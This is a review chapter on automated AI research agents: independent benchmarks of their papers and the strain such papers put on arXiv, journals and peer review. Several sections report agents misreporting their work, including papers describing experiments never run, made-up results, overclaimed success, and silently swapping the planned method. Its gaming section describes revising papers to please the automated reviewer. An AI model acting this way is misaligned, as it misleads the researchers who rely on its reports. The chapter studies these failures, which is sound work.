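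These rates come from ordinary conference submissions, where a clear and complete manuscript is usually a sign of careful work. A system that revises its papers to get better reviews weakens that connection, so the filter would probably let through more bad papers from such systems. The risk is greatest if the system revises against the same reviewer the conference uses.

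## How complete systems perform in independent tests

Independent tests of a complete research system need a way to decide whether the research succeeded. An automated reviewer that reads only the finished paper judges this poorly, so several groups tried other methods in 2026. One group hid the method of a published paper and measured whether an agent could match the paper's score. Others read the code and logs behind each paper, or gave the paper to the scientists who had posed the question. The groups mostly tested general-purpose coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than purpose-built systems like The AI Scientist.

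### Beating a baseline with the method withheld

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) selected five papers from 1,387 that four leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the baselines and the scoring program. An agent receives this code, a research goal and the baseline scores. It must devise, build and run its own method, and the original scoring program then measures the result. The researchers also blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers.

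They compare results across tasks with the ratio

$$\text{normalised performance} = \frac{\text{agent's score}}{\text{withheld method's score}}$$

An agent that matches the published method scores 1. High scores can mislead, because some baselines are nearly as good as the published method. On a continual learning task, in which a network must learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run scored 0.94, but the baseline it was given would have scored 0.99.

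The main agent was GPT-5 in a simple scaffold, and each run was limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. The agent attempted each task three times and beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs. On average, it produced valid results for 26.5% of a task's sub-tasks, which are usually different datasets or settings.

The successful run was on a task about explaining a network's predictions from data recorded over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe it as surpassing the withheld method, but the agent beat that method on only one of the task's two main measures (0.589 against 0.463). On the other, the agent scored 0.525, below both the withheld method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). Its average across the two measures was higher than the withheld method's.

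To find out whether the agent mainly lacked good ideas, the researchers told it the core idea of each withheld method and ran it once more on each task. On two tasks, it built a working version but still finished below the baseline. On a third, which required a program to learn by trial and error, the hint was to train a generator of artificial experience for the program to learn from. The agent restated this idea correctly, but its generator never produced anything, and its final score was about 2% of the withheld method's.

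Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that executing ideas was a bigger obstacle than generating them. But average performance rose from 0.39 to 0.53 with the hint, and the average completion rate from 26.5% to 56%, which suggests that ideas mattered too. Neither conclusion is firm, because each task had only one run with the hint and scores varied enormously between runs without it.

Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had twice the time and money. They completed more sub-tasks (63% and 43%), but by the published scores neither beat the baseline on any of the five tasks. Some failures were basic. In one Claude Code run, the training crashed and its log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed the old timestamp, but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer.

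AI-Scientist-v2 received no score on most tasks. Its prompts included instructions to generate synthetic data, which did not help on tasks that supplied real data. These instructions may also help explain why Luo and colleagues found the same system making up easier datasets.

### Experiments that drift from the idea

Trehan and Chopra (2026) report similar trouble with their own pipeline in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. This was not an independent test, but they describe their failures in as much detail as their success. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged the results. Claude Code, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the programs and the text. Trehan and Chopra started with more than 135 papers and chose four ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the source papers whether the ideas were good and feasible.

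Three of the four attempts failed. One of these was about coordination between several agents, and the other two were about world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action. The fourth produced a paper on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its rules. The paper found that a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks doesn't work well. The Agents4Science conference accepted the paper after reviewing it and checking its code.

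| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Told to find the latest version of a library, Claude Code skipped the search and installed a familiar one |
| Drifting from the plan | When training stalled at 1% of its steps, Claude Code swapped the planned tree search for a simpler standard method |
| Losing track of earlier work | The writing agent relied on recent files, so the draft read like a list of experiments without a motivation |
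| Declaring success too easily | Drafts described the work as the first ever in its field, whatever the results |
| Too little knowledge of the field | The system went on testing a hypothesis when its baseline scored 95% below published results |
| Weak experimental design | One study used a single random seed |

Drift is especially harmful in a closed loop. After Claude Code replaced the tree search, the program could run and produce a score, but the score did not test the hypothesis. A loop that relies only on the score would then choose its next step as if the hypothesis had been tested.

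Four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra did not count the failures. People also helped with the successful attempt. They ended most of the failing experiments themselves, edited the paper in two rounds to improve its flow and tone down its claims, and spotted faulty output that the agents had accepted.

### Papers that look better than their experiments

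*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, the Cornell study that produced the mismatch rates given earlier, examines the papers that agents write with little human involvement. Its test, ResearchArena, gives an agent a topic and short guidelines for each stage of the work. The study tested Kimi Code (running on the model K2.5), Claude Code (on Opus 4.6) and Codex (on GPT-5.4). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

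| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers with too few experiments to support their claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

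The scores in the first row come from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which also scored 200 human papers submitted to the ICLR conference. The rejected papers averaged 5.34 and the accepted ones 5.59. Claude Code's papers fall between the two, but this is limited evidence of their quality because the automated reviewer put accepted and rejected papers only 0.25 points apart, while ICLR's human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart.

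For the second row, all three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the files behind it. The lower scores fit the team's view that reviewers miss weak experiments when they see only the manuscript. But the reviewers and their instructions also changed, so the drop could also mean that these reviewers were stricter. Human inspection provides stronger evidence. Two members of the team inspected each paper and its files, and the team concluded that none of the 117 would meet the standard of a top conference.

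The agents failed in different ways. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, often called the result a pilot study, and rarely misreported it. Kimi Code planned 13.2, spent the least time running them, and made up many of the missing results. The team also reran Codex on the eight topics that need GPUs, using eight H100s instead of a single older GPU, but its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

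### Two questions from unpublished papers

The CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) gives agents long, realistic tasks and studies in detail what they do. Its first task was to develop and publish a mobile app (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the project's test of research ability, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper isn't public, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

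The test used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The "Personas" question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits, each controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The "TabPFN" question was about models that read some labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows. These models give no warning when the new rows differ so much from the labelled ones that accuracy falls. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes, ignores harmless ones, works without the correct labels for the new rows, and uses some feature specific to these models.

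Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web. It could send drafts to several automated reviewers. The original authors wrote the questions and helped set the budgets, but gave no hints about promising approaches.

The agents did all the engineering unaided, apart from one bug in OpenClaw that the team had to fix. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and fetched reviews by email. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The team stepped in two other times, to extend the five-day deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

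The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. The alarm beat two existing methods on artificial changes to the data, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC dropped to 0.60 on real changes. AUROC is the probability that the alarm ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

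The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also made a minor discovery about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly more widely. The agent found that training the model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

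Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures from the logs. The first was poor judgment about what a publishable study requires. The Personas agent chose by hand five main traits that were unusually easy to tell apart. Its automated reviewer flagged this, but listed it among many smaller complaints. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly recommending a weak rejection for papers that the experts rejected outright.

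The agents also lacked creativity once an idea had failed. When a reviewer criticized the design of a study, they narrowed the claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. David Africa, who co-wrote Personas, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

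The agents didn't backtrack far enough to abandon a bad idea and explore again, which a researcher can do even without a new idea. In its first 14 hours, the TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all using small experiments. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours refining a negative result and never changed direction again. The task may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure.

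Both agents managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. The team suspects that agents have learned from human writing how long work takes, and don't realise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

Finally, the agents stopped following instructions as the days went by, which the team calls instruction drift. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. On a long task, a scaffold has to summarise earlier text to make room for new text, and the team thinks this weakened the effect of the instructions. The OpenClaw bug may have made the drift worse, because the workaround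 restarted the TabPFN session 14 times and the Personas session five times, losing context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two runs failed in similar ways, but two runs are not enough to rule it out.

### The repeat, and the limits of two questions

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, the team gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. The new agent again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion, made no original contribution and reported a negative result. But it found real data in which a change had occurred, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

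It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so little remained by the time it began testing one at a larger scale. Both agents therefore failed to match their spending to the work still to be done, which is a broader problem than stopping too early.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an agent had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the CRUX study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Correcting for a modest bias would not raise scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 enough for acceptance, and anyone can verify the page count or the drop from 0.76 to 0.60. The interpretation of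 the logs is more open to bias, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into an early conclusion.

The agents in the experiment left time and money unused, so extra time was not their main need. The experiment doesn't show that a person would have done better in six days, because the original work took months.

The agents' automated reviewers rejected almost every paper, as the human experts did. Neither agent wrote a good paper, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers can distinguish good work from bad or just reject most papers. If an automated reviewer can recognise good research, developers could use its decisions to train better agents.

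### Follow-ups with the conditions stated in advance

A larger test from October 2026 uses a checklist instead of an expert's overall verdict. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The scientists also listed what a successful follow-up would have to establish, and the agents were given this list before they started.

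The checklist covers integrity, completeness and whether the work reaches the scientist's standard. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of items passed under these three headings, a submission is valid only if

$$p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1$$

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds to continue unfinished work. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that did not match its records. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents did not pass it on any problem.

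A single failed item makes a submission invalid, so an agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 30 independent items would pass them all only 40% of the time. GPT-6-Astra, which had the best integrity results, was also the judge and may have been lenient towards its own work. Leniency can't explain why it produced no valid paper, though excessive strictness could. Claude Opus 5 drafted the checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to correct them.

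### Which failures persist

The clearest improvement is in engineering. The agents of late 2025 misread frozen logs and could not get a training run to finish, while those in the CRUX experiment repaired their own machines. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 21% on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. On a matched subset, it scored 27% and people scored 41%. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have since become much better at reproducing published research. Larger budgets, as well as better models, probably contributed to the difference between ResearchGym and CRUX, since a CRUX agent could spend 300 times as much on model use as GPT-5 could in ResearchGym's standard runs.

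Agents have improved less at deciding what to do when a result is disappointing. In ResearchGym, more than 20 runs on continual learning all used versions of the same recipe under different names, and giving the best run of each task 12 more hours did not improve the results. The CRUX agents began with more varied ideas but settled too early on weak evidence. Lee and colleagues also found in their logs that agents backtracked too little, checked their own work too leniently and tended to reduce the scope of the task.

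The largest collection of failures is in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). Fei, Liu and colleagues turned published papers into 100 tasks, hid the findings, and ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on each. A judging agent then searched the files from all 800 runs for 45 failure patterns that human experts had identified. It agreed with the experts fairly well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model that saw only the transcripts scored 0.53, which is further evidence that a judge needs the code and data.

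The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations, including the one with Claude Opus 4.8. Fei and colleagues say they all arise because agents don't check their conclusions against their findings or question how they got there. They attribute this to the models rather than the scaffolds, but the experiment can't separate the two because each model ran in only one scaffold (six in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI). The CRUX repeat also changed both the model and the scaffold. The two studies show that the failures occur in more than one product, but a scaffold that forces an agent to start again might still reduce them.

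The tests disagree most about honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in the two CRUX papers, and noted that the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both papers, yet it failed the integrity check on all 15 problems in *Into the Unknown*. The difference must be partly due to how honesty was defined. Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to hide or distort results, while a careless mismatch between paper and records is enough to fail a checklist. The CRUX scaffold also told the main agent to double-check its sub-agents, and it caught five false results before they reached a final draft. This is limited evidence that a scaffold can improve honesty even when it can't supply judgment.

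These findings are consistent with the recent proofs in mathematics. An agent can use a proof checker to determine exactly when it has succeeded, which helps greatly if it can't judge its own progress. In an open-ended study, the agent has to decide for itself which experiment would answer the question and when the evidence is good enough.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies give a more optimistic account of their own research. Kirgis and colleagues describe three examples from 2026. In April, Anthropic researchers reported that a group of agents had improved a method for training a stronger model under a weaker one's supervision, and had outperformed people in a limited comparison. In June, Anthropic's post "When AI Builds Itself" cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped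 with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's safety and capabilities does not mention this.

These reports are compatible with the outside tests. The April experiment gave the agents a score to improve, so it was closer to a Kaggle competition than to the CRUX questions. OpenAI described help with a project, and an agent that does all the engineering could easily save weeks of work while people still choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI development might speed up greatly even if agents can't handle open-ended questions, because nobody knows how much of that development depends on them.

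Outsiders can't easily check the companies' accounts, partly because they may not have access to the same capabilities. Anthropic deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so the CRUX team could not test the company's strongest model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how safety filters also complicated evaluations of Fable 5. When a filter flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps passed it to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Most evaluators used the programming interface, where Fable 5 refused to answer flagged prompts. They had to either count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try instead.

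## What automated papers do to the scientific literature

Most papers by automated research systems have been weak so far, but they are cheap to make. In September 2026, researchers submitted 40,363 papers to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review). The agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* wrote papers for about $9 each. Producing 40,363 papers would cost roughly $360,000 at that price, or about $45 million at FARS's $1,120 per paper. Nobody knows how many of that month's submissions came from such systems, and the question is harder to answer because public debate treats several kinds of paper as one.

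### Three kinds of paper

| Kind of paper | What researchers can measure | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Human research, written up with AI help | Statistical traces of a language model in the text, and authors' disclosures | Whether the model polished the text or wrote it |
| Fabricated papers, reporting research that nobody did | Invented references and leftover chatbot remarks | Careful fabrications |
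| Research that an automated system carried out | Papers that developers release under the system's name | Papers that people submit as their own |

Chatbot-edited papers, fabricated papers and papers by automated systems are different enough that evidence about one kind supports few conclusions about the others. A chemist who asks a chatbot to correct their English has still done the experiments. A fabricated paper describes experiments that were never run, whoever wrote the text. An automated system may have run every experiment it describes and still be wrong about what happened, as CodeScientist was when it compared two agents that moved at random.

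The only firm counts of automated research come from people who chose to label it as automated. FARS produced 166 papers, The AI Scientist's developers submitted three to a workshop, and Agents4Science received 253 complete papers, many with substantial human help. Together they equal about 1% of one month's submissions to arXiv. Software that detects machine-written text can't count the rest, because it estimates whether a machine wrote the text, which doesn't show whether one ran the experiments.

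### More papers for the same readers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The organisers tripled the reviewing committee to 28,000 people, which cut the number of submissions per member by about a third but shifted the strain to recruiting reviewers. After AAAI removed submissions that broke its rules, 22,977 papers each got at least two human reviews. If a review takes three hours, that is about 138,000 hours, or 70 years of full-time work, nearly all of it unpaid.

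arXiv's figures go back further. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. At the earlier pace, September 2026 would have brought about 24,700 papers, so more than 15,000 need another explanation. AI tools are the obvious candidate, but the total doesn't separate research that went faster from papers that should not exist.

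The month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

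Automated papers can do harm before anyone believes a false result, because they take up reviewers' time. A paper now takes much less effort to produce than it used to, but a careful reviewer still needs as long to understand it. As submissions increase, organisers have to find more reviewers, accept longer delays or give each paper less attention. Reviewers can also pass the work to a language model, and more than half of the researchers in a survey that Verma cites had used AI tools while reviewing.

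Journal editors also report that weak papers have become harder to spot. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". Editors could once reject some papers quickly for confused writing, but now they have to follow the argument to find the gap. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* that submissions to another journal, *Business and Information Systems Engineering*, rose from 96 in 2010 to 602 in 2025. Neither account shows how much of the increase is due to AI.

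### Seventy-six disclosures

Most journals ask authors to say if they used AI. He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI writing assistance in the methods or acknowledgments. Their study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, was published in PNAS in February 2026.

The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. In the first quarter of 2025, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies a share of around 17%. He and Bu interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. The ratio is rough, because their method estimates AI content across a large group of papers and can't classify individual papers. It can also mistake formulaic technical prose, or the style of people writing in a second language, for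 machine text. Some journals collect disclosures in cover letters or submission forms, where this search would not have found them. None of these problems comes close to explaining a gap of 40 to 1.

He and Bu also compared 5,114 leading journals using abstracts from 5.2 million papers. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had an AI policy: 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use by authors, and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy for the rest. AI content grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference. Some policies were too recent to have affected papers already in preparation, so the policies could look more effective in later data.

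One reason authors don't disclose their use of AI is that they expect to be punished for it. An article in The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) reports that many researchers regard AI writing as similar to plagiarism and try to make it undetectable. Its author, who owns a manuscript-editing company, says that requests to remove traces of AI from text have surged. The author has a commercial interest in the subject, but also sees what clients ask for.

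Almost all journals with disclosure rules allow authors to use AI for help with writing. If authors rarely disclose this permitted use, they are even less likely to disclose that a machine chose the hypothesis and ran the tests.

### Invented references

References are easier to audit than authorship because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by searching for each cited title in large scholarly databases. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise in the failure rate above its level before ChatGPT.

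By August 2025, invented works made up an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these three collections and a fourth gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

A separate audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references than the study by Zhao and colleagues. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises both. The Lancet audit confirmed 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Both audits used PubMed Central, but their 2025 rates work out to about 0.3 fabricated references per 100 papers in the Lancet audit and about 14 in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

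The methods explain at least part of the difference. The Lancet audit checked only references with a standard identifier, such as a DOI, and counted a reference only if its details didn't match the identifier and its title was missing from the databases. It would miss invented references with no identifier, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues can count those references, but their figure is a statistical excess, not a list of confirmed cases. Both audits show a steep rise, and that finding is more reliable than either figure. Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference.

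The rise in unmatched references seems to come mostly from papers with only a few of them. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is more consistent with researchers accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them than with wholesale fabrication. Researchers whose papers had invented references also tended to have published much less before.

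Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% get past arXiv's moderators, who don't normally audit reference lists. When the researchers traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there. Specialists in language models also cite invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports them in nearly 300 papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers at the most recent conference.

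Some fields have had only a few invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 in 14 papers on computing education. At the field's largest conference in the sample, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Automatic reference checkers can help, but they also reject real sources. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had serious errors.

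| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

A third of the references in this test were faulty, compared with fewer than one in 200 on arXiv. If RefChecker made errors at the same rates on arXiv papers, it would flag about 510 of every 1,000 references, only about four of them invented. The test documents may have been unusually difficult, so false alarms could be less frequent in practice.

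### How false findings pile up

A paper with accurate references can still report a false result. If a system tests many hypotheses and writes up only the ones that appear to work, a reviewer who sees only the papers can't tell how many others the system tested. Seven of the 13 CodeScientist papers that passed outside review failed a later check of their code and results.

The damage depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. If π is the share that is true, α is the chance that a test wrongly supports a false hypothesis, and P is the chance that it detects a true one, then

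$$\text{share of positive findings that are false} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi P}$$

If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and tests detect half of those, the tests produce 50 true findings. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the 900 false hypotheses produce another 45 positive findings. Almost half of the positive findings are then wrong, even though every test met the usual standard. If sloppy methods raise the false-positive rate to 20%, there are 180 false findings and the same 50 true ones.

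Cheap generation can change this result in several ways.

| What changes | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (1,000 hypotheses, 5% rate) | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| The false-positive rate rises to 20% | 50 | 180 | 78% |
| The system tries each hypothesis five times and reports any success | 97 | 204 | 68% |
| It tests ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality | 500 | 450 | 47% |
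| It adds 9,000 hypotheses of which only 100 are true | 100 | 490 | 83% |

Five independent tries raise the effective false-positive rate from 5% to 23%, a higher rate than the sloppy methods produce. Five tries also detect nearly all the true hypotheses, so the overall result is not quite as bad. The last row shows the case where people used to test only their most promising ideas because experiments were expensive, and a system now tests the rest too.

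Testing ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality produces the same share of false findings, but the capacity for checking doesn't grow with the number of papers. Suppose a field can carefully repeat 95 findings a year, and that this always exposes the false ones. In the original case, the field checks all 95 of its findings, removes the 45 false ones and leaves readers with 50 true ones. After the tenfold increase, it produces 950 findings and still checks 95. If it picks them at random, it removes about 45 false findings and leaves about 405, alongside 500 true ones.

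Cheap experiments can also reduce the problem. If the system publishes only those of the 95 original findings that it can repeat on fresh data, about two false findings and 25 true ones remain. A larger second test that detects 90% of true effects would keep 45 of the 50 true findings. The extra runs cost little compared with the original search, but they only remove findings that arose by chance. A false finding caused by a bug in the program or a flaw shared by both datasets would pass again.

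### When systems read each other's papers

Automated systems also read the literature, so an error in one paper can become an input to the next. NovelSeek looks for papers relevant to its task, and CodeScientist combines papers at random. Neither procedure checks whether the findings are true. Suppose one system publishes a chance finding that a certain kind of memory helps agents play games. A second system retrieves the paper, assumes the result is true and designs a better version of that memory. If its score happens to go up, it publishes the result and cites the first paper. A third system then finds two papers that appear to support the original claim, although nobody has tested that claim again.

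The uncertainty compounds when a study relies on more than one finding. If 53% of published findings are true, as in the original example, the chance that two unrelated findings are both true is 28%. With the 20% false-positive rate, the chance is under 5%.

The chain can end if a system runs the earlier method as its baseline and finds that it doesn't work. This check is much easier when the earlier paper comes with code, as the FARS papers do. The chain is more likely to continue with background claims, which a system cites but never tests.

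Nobody has measured how often false machine-made findings spread in this way, but invented references are a small-scale example. As a last resort, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. The rule is sensible because many real works are missing from the databases, but an invented work could pass the check once enough papers had copied it. A research system that checks its references against citation records has the same weakness.

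Language models may also narrow what later researchers read. Researchers credited in invented references have about 69% more publications than those credited in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias towards prominent authors among the real references in the same papers. Language models presumably suggested many of those references too, though Zhao and colleagues can't confirm this for any one of them.

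### New rules at arXiv

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year.

| When | Rule |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review elsewhere first |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author, and an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
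| 1 October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time |

According to The Decoder, the first rule technically only enforced an existing one, since arXiv had never officially accepted such articles and had let its moderators decide whether to allow them.

arXiv's one-year ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model wrote. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban ends, arXiv will accept an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. The Next Web reports that one offence is enough, but that a section chair has to confirm each ban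 and authors can appeal. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that it finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints.

In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026), Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce its penalties on a large scale. An estimate by Zhao and colleagues supports this, putting the number of invented references in papers posted to arXiv in August 2025 alone at 3,353. The ban is also aimed at carelessness, so a system that checks its references would escape it. ScientistOne invented none of its 337 references, yet at least one of its papers described a method that was not in the code.

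Boboris calls the October cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out best practice and improves its tools. According to the notice, few people before AI could write enough papers to need a limit, and moderators dealt with those people individually. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Under the cap, one person would need almost seven years to post the 166 papers that FARS wrote in 17 days, but 83 people could post them in a month.

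arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap had no visible effect on the total, though one month is too short to judge it. It may still have helped moderators if it stopped the few authors who took up most of their time.

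### Rules at journals, conferences and presses

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and allow time to write a policy, which the server released in March 2026. Because the pause applied by topic, it excluded human research on AI models, while automated papers on other topics could still be accepted.

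Journal rules on AI mostly cover authorship and disclosure. Blake cites a tracker of 50 publisher and society policies from October and November 2026, in which 46 rule out AI authors and 45 require disclosure. Blake also reports that in August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, made undisclosed AI use grounds for retraction. Disclosure rules vary by publisher. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration before the references, and Springer Nature now recommends disclosure even for low-risk language editing. Enago, a company that sells services to authors, says SAGE doesn't require authors to disclose AI that only refines their own text.

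Under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, as Enago describes them, authors acknowledge AI help with writing at the end of a paper and describe AI used for data collection or analysis in the methods section. They would therefore disclose an automated study in the methods section. A ban on AI authors requires a person to sign the paper but doesn't reveal that the study was automated. That person is responsible for the content, which helps if someone later finds an error.

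Conferences have taken opposite approaches to automated papers. Agents4Science required an AI system as first author. The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading language-processing conference, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review.

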